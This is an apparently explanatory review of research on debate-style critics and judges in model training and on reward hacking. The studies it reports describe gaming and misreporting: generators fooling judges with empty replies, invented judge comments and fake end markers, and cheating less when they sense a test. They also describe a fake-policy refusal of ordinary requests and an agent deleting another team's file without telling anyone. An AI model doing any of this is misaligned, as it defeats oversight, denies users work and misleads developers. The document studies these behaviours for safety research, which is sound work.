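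Judges and critics can also go wrong by adopting the generator's framing of the problem. In one puzzle, the Opus generator explained its grid as four copies of the input, some flipped. The judge, working without a critic, checked the rows the generator had pointed to and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells, although one of the puzzle's examples contradicted the generator's rule. Adopting the generator's framing accounted for at least 89% of the wrong acceptances on puzzles. Critics also did so in most cases where they missed a flaw, and a critic that shares the generator's mistaken assumption gives the judge no reason to question it.

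The critic invented objections to under 2% of puzzle answers, but the rate reached 11% on code, probably because false objections to code are easier to make plausible. A false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, while a judge that can't run a program may believe a mistaken account of what it does. In one coding case, the critic left out a step when tracing a correct program, then repeated the same trace after the generator pointed out the omission.

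The evidence for the two conditions is limited. Both held in the three pairings that improved and both failed in the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show how much each matters on its own. No person checked the Claude model's labels for the judges' behavior. Elasky and colleagues later suspected that even the successful judges were largely accepting the critic's conclusions without checking them. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems. Still, the evidence that the critic must be better than the judge is stronger than the evidence that the judge must check carefully.

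### What mathematics added

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added about 740 competition problems in mathematics, using the three pairings they had tested on code.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Answer alone | With defense | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
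| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

They count the first two as successes, which makes five successes in eight combinations of models and task. But they compare debate with consultancy, and on mathematics the generator's defense made every judge 7 to 11 points worse. The gpt-oss judge did better after a debate than after a defense, but no better than when it read only the answer.

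A developer who wants grades doesn't need to let the generator defend itself, so the fairer comparison is usually with the judge reading alone. Compared with that, a single critique clearly helped in four of the eight combinations: both sets of puzzles, and the larger Qwen pairing on code and mathematics. The gain in mathematics was 7 points.

A reader of the study also objected that macro-F1 favors judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers, so a critique could raise the score just by making the judge accept less often. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the same as Gupta and Joshi's factor and is 0 for a judge that guesses, however often it accepts. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant in all five combinations. In plain accuracy, the advantage was about 11 points on puzzles, 8 on code, and 2.5 and 5 on mathematics.

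In every pairing in the study, the critic and judge came from the same family of models, so they may overlook the same errors, and testing more problems wouldn't fix this. A critic from another family might raise objections that the judge would miss on its own, or ones that the judge interprets less accurately. All the tasks also have answers that a program can check, so the results may not carry over to tasks with less clear-cut answers.

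### Why not make the critic the judge?

If a critique helps only when the critic is better than the judge, a developer might as well let the critic do the grading. The results partly support this objection. In the pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 after reading a critique was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the weaker judge added little or no accuracy.

But separating the critic from the judge helped even when both models were equally strong. The researchers repeated the code experiment with the larger Qwen model as generator, critic and judge. It scored 0.801 judging alone and 0.847 with a critique from another copy of itself. The gain of about 5 points remained with the simpler instructions. With the same critiques, the smaller judge scored 0.846, better than the larger model judging alone. This may be because the critic focuses on looking for a flaw, and the judge can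 then focus on the one it names.

A separate judge also matters because a critic that gained from every rejection and had the final say could reject every answer. A judge can prevent this only if it disregards objections it can't confirm. Recall dropped when the critic was wrong, which suggests that these judges often accepted such objections. The experiment doesn't show how well a judge protects against a dishonest critic, because its critics had no incentive to mislead. The reader who questioned macro-F1 called the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

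### People as judges, and judges as yardsticks

Carro and colleagues had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft or "mirror life", while another copy defended a false one. The judge said which statement it believed before and after reading the debate. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

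Human judges who heard both sides improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who heard only one side did not improve. That is a sizable correction of mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. AI judges started out much more accurate and improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did no better. People may therefore benefit from debates that confuse a model, but the human judges also had more room to improve.

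These studies could count a judge's errors because they had an answer key. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) show how much the results can depend on the measurement when a model's verdict replaces the key. They gave critiques to five models that had answered questions about cause and effect, and let each model revise its answers. Using two different models to decide which answers were right, they counted the wrong answers that became right and subtracted the right answers that became wrong.

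| Model revising its answers | Net gain according to GPT-4o | Net gain according to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

GPT-4o's grades showed critiques helping four of the five models, but GPT-5.2's grades of the same answers showed them helping only one. Chang and Geng conclude that using a weaker judge obscures how readily models give up correct answers when criticized. GPT-5.2 is probably the more reliable judge, but the comparison doesn't establish which count is right. It does show that changing only the judge can reverse a reported benefit from critiques.

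Xi and colleagues found that critiques can improve revised answers even when the critic's verdicts are poor. The critic can also be weaker than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), small models criticized the answers of larger ones, which then tried again. On a test of following detailed instructions, the larger model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On 60 competition math problems, of which the critic could solve only 40% itself, the larger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

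Some of the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the score on the instruction test still reached 68.3%. They did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the two effects. Still, a vague hint to look again can be enough for a model capable of fixing its answer, but it is much less useful to a judge, which has to decide whether the answer is wrong.

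## How do models exploit a grader they are trained against?

Training reinforces whatever a grader accepts, so a kind of wrong answer that was rare at first can become the generator's usual one. In most documented cases, a judge or a program graded alone, without a critic.

### How an exploit takes hold

An exploit spreads only if the generator sometimes produces it and the grader accepts it. If a pattern appears in 1% of answers and the generator writes eight answers to each question, about one group of eight in 13 will contain it, which is frequent enough for training to reinforce it. A pattern that appears once in a million answers will probably never turn up in a run of 100,000.

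Training reinforces the pattern more strongly on hard questions, where the judge accepts fewer other answers. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, and a judge that scores 1 or 0 accepts one of them, a bluff. Under GRPO, the bluff gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If the eight answers to an easy question include the same bluff and six correct answers, and the judge accepts all seven, the bluff gets only +0.38. Hard questions are also the ones developers have most to gain from training on.

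Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that shows why the generator's initial outputs matter. The models could overwrite the tests that graded them, and two of eight learned to do so without extra fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks, before reinforcement learning began. Two of the six started hacking within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama 3.1 8B, hacked little or not at all, so a few examples can teach a model to hack but don't always.

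It also matters whether answers containing the pattern tend to be right. Egashira and colleagues, who planted the "Certainly" and "python" defects in a perfect checker, measure this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a pattern t, work out the advantage each would have had under the perfect checker, and average the results:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t

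C(t) is positive if answers with the pattern are right more often than other answers to the same questions, and negative if they are wrong more often. Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as the planted defect and found four typical outcomes.

| Phrase at the start of training | Goes with right answers (C above 0) | Goes with wrong answers (C below 0) |
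|---|---|---|
| Common | accuracy stalls | accuracy collapses |
| Rare | the phrase spreads along with right answers, and accuracy stalls | the phrase dies out and does little harm |

A rare phrase that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear because most rewarded answers don't contain it. These are tendencies in one arithmetic task. Calculating C(t) also requires ground truth, which limits how useful C(t) is for predicting exploits before training.

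### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one exploit when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw each question with its reference answer and decided whether the generator's response matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The generator had stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs eventually consisted of one such phrase.

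The judge was given the correct answer and only had to detect that the response contained no answer. Zhao and colleagues measured how common this failure was by giving a range of judges ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on one of the five test sets, a set that covers many subjects.

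| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The two strongest models resisted well here, though o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another test set. The large Qwen model accepted far more empty responses than the small one, so size alone did not help. Neither asking judges to reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably helped. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, perhaps because a judge that sees the question starts to solve it and then grades its own solution.

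To correct the fault, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on examples of it. They had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. A typical fragment contains only a statement that the solver must find two sets and their intersection. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the mixture. The smaller model accepted none of the ten responses on the test set above, and its verdicts on ordinary answers still agreed closely with people's. The larger model still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on another set.

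They tested the repaired judges only on fixed lists of responses, not as graders in training. Gupta and Joshi report a later experiment that trained models against a repaired judge. With the unrepaired judge, five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on the tokens that had fooled it prevented every such collapse. But a new search found other tokens that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

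Overlong answers can also defeat a judge. In Gaia2, a benchmark for AI agents described in a February 2026 paper, strings of code overwhelmed the model judging the agents' work.

### Credit for what an answer leaves out

Answers that exploit a rubric are harder for a reader to spot than empty ones because they are real attempts that earn more credit than they deserve. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and a judge decided which ones the answer met. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded some training runs, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, graded others.

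Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues asked three frontier models from different developers whether the answer met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. Because the check covers only new credits, it measures what the model is currently learning, rather than mistakes that were there from the start.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
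|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (gpt-oss-120b) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training on medical questions with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with the false share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

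The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not its dose when the criterion asked for both. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, the answer discussed the right topic without making the required point. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Training changed how often the mistakes occurred but had little effect on the kinds of mistakes made.

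Even with the strong judge, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Gupta and Joshi report that models judging without a rubric preferred the untrained generator's answers on 78% of prompts, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained generator's. Most of the rubrics' criteria rewarded an answer for including something. A better judge can't correct this, because it would apply the same rubric.

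### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether having a judge reason before it scores protects against exploitation. They used general requests that have no answer key, such as essays and advice, and treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, which they called the gold-standard judge, as ground truth. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, having been trained to imitate the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues then trained three small generators against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, while the gold judge scored the results.

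Nearly every generator eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge it trained against. When the training judge did not reason, the gold judge's scores fell as training went on, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Larger training judges only delayed the fall. When the training judge had learned the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps.

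A small judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict the result. The next table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | low |
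| 4B, reasoning, but not the gold judge's | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, but not the gold judge's | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high |

The apparent success in the last two rows is misleading, as the answers show. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the Llama 3.1 8B generator refused, citing a platform policy. It marked the end of its response and added a note saying that the refusal was correct, as if posing as the judge. It then wrote out the made-up policy, which banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

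The gold judge gave these refusals high scores even though its instructions included rules against manipulative answers. Liu and colleagues then added rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The refusals also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training. On the popular Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The table shows win rates for two versions of the Llama generator, one trained with a judge that scored single answers and one with a judge that compared pairs.

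| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On these figures, a small model from 2024 nearly matched o3, one of the best models of 2025. The version trained with a pairwise judge restated the user's request and added requirements that its own answer met but its opponent's might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own. The answers also contained fake end-of-text markers and repeated self-praise.

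Liu and colleagues conclude that judges that reason are more effective for training models to earn high scores from the gold judge, but that models trained on them can learn outputs that deceive stronger judges. The second finding weakens the first, because the gold judge's scores had stopped measuring quality. Ye and Benton's method of stopping training when a stronger model's scores begin to fall would not have detected this.

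Small judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning probably picked up its weaknesses, so a generator that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold judge. Training against small judges that reasoned in their own way led to ordinary reward hacking, and the gold judge scored the resulting answers poorly. Imitation doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, but OpenAI made both it and the gold judge, so they may share weaknesses. The other two generators did less well on Arena-Hard, so it is unclear how often training finds exploits that also work on other judges.

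### Which errors do harm?

Studies disagree about whether an imperfect grader is good enough or ruins training. In their synthesis, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these studies disagree because they tested different kinds of error. In one experiment, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions at random left a Qwen model at 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. Errors that the generator could learn to trigger did the most damage, causing progress to stall or collapse.

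Some systematic errors are almost harmless because the generator can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite programming tests that passed some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by about 8 points without reducing accuracy on new problems. Graders that wrongly reject answers tend to delay learning more than they misdirect it. Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic.

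*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports an experiment that trained small models for 150 steps against graders with different defects, on a task where a program can grade reasoning exactly. The model reads an AI agent's request to use a tool, along with ten features such as the user's role and the target website, and explains why a fixed set of rules allows or blocks the request. The program can identify which features settled the decision, so it can give each explanation a true score between 0 and 1, which falls if the explanation omits a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one. The explanations scored 0.73 before training.

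| Grader's defect | True score on new questions | Grader's own score at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| One rule is missing | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Similar features count as the same | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| A language model reads the explanations | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.71 | 1.00 |
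| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The grader with a missing rule gave scores that were far too low, but training with it worked about as well as training with the exact grader. It still ranked most pairs of explanations correctly, and a method like GRPO mostly uses the ranking. Selection error, the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, was below 0.1 for the graders in rows two to four.

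The last grader, with a selection error of 0.21, checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features never lowers the score on that measure, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The grader that checked only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance. It soon gave every answer full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

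Random grading errors can also do harm. In the table, misreading 15% of features did about as much harm as ignoring irrelevant ones. With ten features, an error rate of 15% per feature affects about 80% of explanations, far more than flipping 15% of verdicts would. The paper claims that wrong rankings do two to three times as much damage when the grader is too generous as when it is too strict. A generous grader rewards bad answers, which the model can learn to produce, while a strict one mostly fails to reward good answers. Generosity was also worse in a second set of runs, but the margin of error was too wide to confirm by how much. Padding did less harm in those runs, lowering the true score by 0.02 to 0.10 points instead of about 0.2.

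The fourth row's finding that a language model judge was harmless comes from a single run of 150 steps. Liu and colleagues trained their generators for at least 700 steps before the gold judge's scores began to climb steeply, so a short run may end before the model finds an exploit.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest another reason studies disagree. A model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes that answer more likely on others. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the right product and one chosen wrong number for each problem. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong number, and kept the grader's error rate on a fixed test constant.

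| | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, each wrong number accepted on one problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, one wrong number accepted on all problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Training on the other 63 problems teaches the model to avoid a wrong number that is accepted on only one, but when the number is accepted on all 64, no problem discourages it. The result in the last row ranged from 2% to 56% of accepted answers across the ten runs, and in half of them the share ended below where it started. A firmer finding is that, at every learning rate where training worked, cheating rose with the number of problems that shared an error. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

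This would help explain why "Solution" spread so easily in the run Zhao and colleagues describe, since the judge accepted the same word on many unrelated questions. It also affects which errors are worth fixing first. In the multiplication task, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### Do models learn to aim at the grader itself?

So far, exploits have spread because the generator happened to write something that the grader accepted. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Such a model would look well behaved whenever the grader rewarded what the developer wanted. To distinguish it from a model that is well behaved, researchers have to test it where the grader rewards something else.

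Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fake documents, such as articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference. The measure is

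(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leaders prefer them)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues report the difference in log-odds, so that an effect still shows when a habit's rate is already near 0% or 100%. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

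They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that improved its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether its rival was users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the results changed comparatively little across versions. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

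In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
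| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to cheat. The rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader valued honesty, even though the leaders supposedly wanted the task finished, so its good behavior depended on what it thought would earn a reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

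Models that had learned to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. The coding style of gpt-oss-120b favored the grader by 33 percentage points before training in reward hacking and by 86 points afterward. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points.

A model that tries to get the grader's approval may not need to find an exploit by chance. It can reason about what the grader is likely to accept and try that, so an exploit that would otherwise be too rare to matter could appear early in training. Højmark and colleagues did not test this directly. Their results also come from unfinished versions of an older model, and they can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the two sets of documents.

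Newer models appear to cheat much less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report on 6 December 2026 about the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The findings come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests. Its reward hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

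These figures compare OpenAI and Anthropic with their rivals, not with their own earlier models. Gray Swan also tests finished products, while Højmark and colleagues studied versions without safety training, so the two sets of results don't conflict. A model with a low rate as a finished product may still have exploited graders during training. A few months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

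A low cheating rate may also depend on signs that the model is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment designed to elicit cheating. Version 5.1 took a shortcut in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%, which suggests a real improvement. When a line at the start of the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, version 5.1's rate barely changed, falling to 53%, while version 5.2's fell to 7%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment. Still, a model that aimed at the grader would also cheat less when it detected that the test measured cheating.

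## Does adding a critic stop the generator from gaming the judge?

In the largest training experiment so far, adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and stopped the generator's accuracy from falling after its peak. The peak rose by only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues published this experiment in August 2026 and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting the best of many samples and found that a fixed critic worked about as well.

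### A generator that outgrows its judge

The DeepMind experiment used a private collection of mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, with half for training and half for measurement. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge.

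On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was grading solutions to problems it often couldn't solve.

Kenton and colleagues compared three graders: the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and a program that checked the final answer against an answer key. The run with the program shows roughly how well training could go with an almost error-free grader. In the other runs, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. They ran the judge alone three times with different random seeds and the program once. The four runs with a critic differed in the critic's word limit or prompt.

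### The judge alone

When the judge graded alone, the generator's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's agreement with the answer key, measured by MCC, declined steadily.

The generator had learned to write text made to look like it came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the steps of the solution.

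In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, at various times of the day. The secretary always types the top letter. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile, which gives 2^7 = 128 combinations. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the earlier letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all the combinations gives the correct answer, 704.

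After its calculation, the generator added invented comments from the critic, which "can't find flaws", and from the judge, which found the logic clean. This run had no critic, though the prompt had told the generator to expect one. The judge accepted the answer without detecting that its summary of the solution put letter 9 last in the typing order, while the solution put it first.

Such habits may spread so easily because a phrase that sways the judge can work on nearly any problem, while mathematical skill is partly specific to each kind. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. With the answer key as grader, the generator then scored higher on the training problems but lower on new ones, so part of what it learned applied only to the problems it had practiced. With the judge alone as grader, reward carried over to new problems much better. Li, Pandey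 and Chen saw a similar effect in their multiplication experiment. If the judge is easy to fool on even a few problems, the generator could therefore learn to fool it on many others.

### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, leveled off about 40% of the way through training, and stayed close to its peak. The table gives the peak accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over the runs with each grader.

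| Grader | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarize this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, and the share recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

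The critic helped the generator solve about two more problems in every hundred. If the intervals are symmetric, the true gain could be between about 0.7 and 3.5 points, or 15% to 75% of a 4.67-point gap. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent and the answer-key figure comes from a single run.

The stability matters more to a developer than the two points. The researchers used the answer key to find each run's peak, but a developer grading essays or research plans would not have one. Such a developer, training with a judge alone, will probably continue past the peak and end up with a worse model than the 72.6% suggests. With a critic, stopping late made the model only slightly worse in these runs.

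Late in training with a critic, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't use the other tricks that had worked on the judge alone.

One late solution shows how the critic helped. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of two sums, E and F, that add up to 8. E is the sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1, and those numbers are the roots of a cubic equation. The generator worked out that E must be at least about 3.62, treated that bound as the minimum, and used it to calculate the answer. The critic objected that E can't equal 3.62, because the cubic would then have only one real root.

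The judge confirmed this. At that value, the cubic could have three real roots only if all three were equal. Since their product is 1, each would have to be 1, and their sum would be 3 instead of 3.62. The judge also tried at length to find the true minimum and failed, but this contradiction was enough to show that the solution was wrong.

### Could slower training explain the result?

The comparison between the judge alone and the judge with a critic isn't entirely fair. With a critic, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate and gave half of each batch to critiques, so the generator changed less with each step. That alone could delay gaming. The three runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seeds, so they can't rule this out.

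Slow training probably isn't the whole explanation, because the generator still changed enough to reach a higher accuracy than it ever did with the judge alone. It also seems to have largely finished learning well before the end of the run. The researchers saved versions of the model throughout training and matched generators against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later. Newer generators did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and newer critics did better against a given generator until about 25%. Win rates were fairly steady after that, and there was no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

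Kenton and colleagues can't say exactly why the peak was higher, but they guess that a judge that stays accurate lets the generator keep learning mathematics longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn reward. A run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would help check this.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

In a second set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then barely solve problems on its own, so it had to rely on what the players wrote.

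The weakened judge deteriorated fastest when it worked alone, more slowly with a critic, and slowest when the generator could also write a rebuttal. Accuracy was likewise lowest with the judge alone and highest with the rebuttal. With a rebuttal, the generator trained by the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as the one trained by the normal judge with a critic.

The weakened judge made more mistakes from the start, but with a rebuttal its MCC fell only about as fast as the normal judge's did with a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast MCC falls may matter more than where it starts. This agrees with Gupta and Joshi's analysis, in which steady errors mostly slow learning and learnable errors misdirect it.

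Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge in preliminary runs. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from them in tests that involved no training. Rebuttals may help mainly when the judge is too weak to dismiss a bad critique on its own. In one example, the generator had correctly solved a problem about numbers x and y for which x^y = y^x. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The generator replied that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer.

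Many of the exchanges were less reasonable. As training went on, the generator filled its rebuttals with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Users would not see this directly, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer. Kenton and colleagues explain that the later turns serve only to make the training reward more accurate. But such rebuttals could also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer, and they regard the benefit of the extra turn as tentative.

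### Players told to mislead

The researchers also tested whether the training reward could overcome instructions to deceive. They told the generator to solve each problem in its hidden scratchpad, then write a convincing solution with a subtle mistake that changed the final answer.

At first the generator obeyed the instruction to give wrong answers, though often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n for which n and its square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root are all different after rounding down. The generator tested five cases, found that none worked, and then answered 1024 without explanation, which the judge rejected. In another solution, the generator revealed its instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

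Accuracy started much lower in these runs but recovered to about the same peak as with the normal instructions, with or without a critic. Late in training, the generator was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems, probably because a correct solution is usually easier to defend than a false one, at least until the generator learns to fool the judge. The judge's verdicts again stayed more reliable with a critic.

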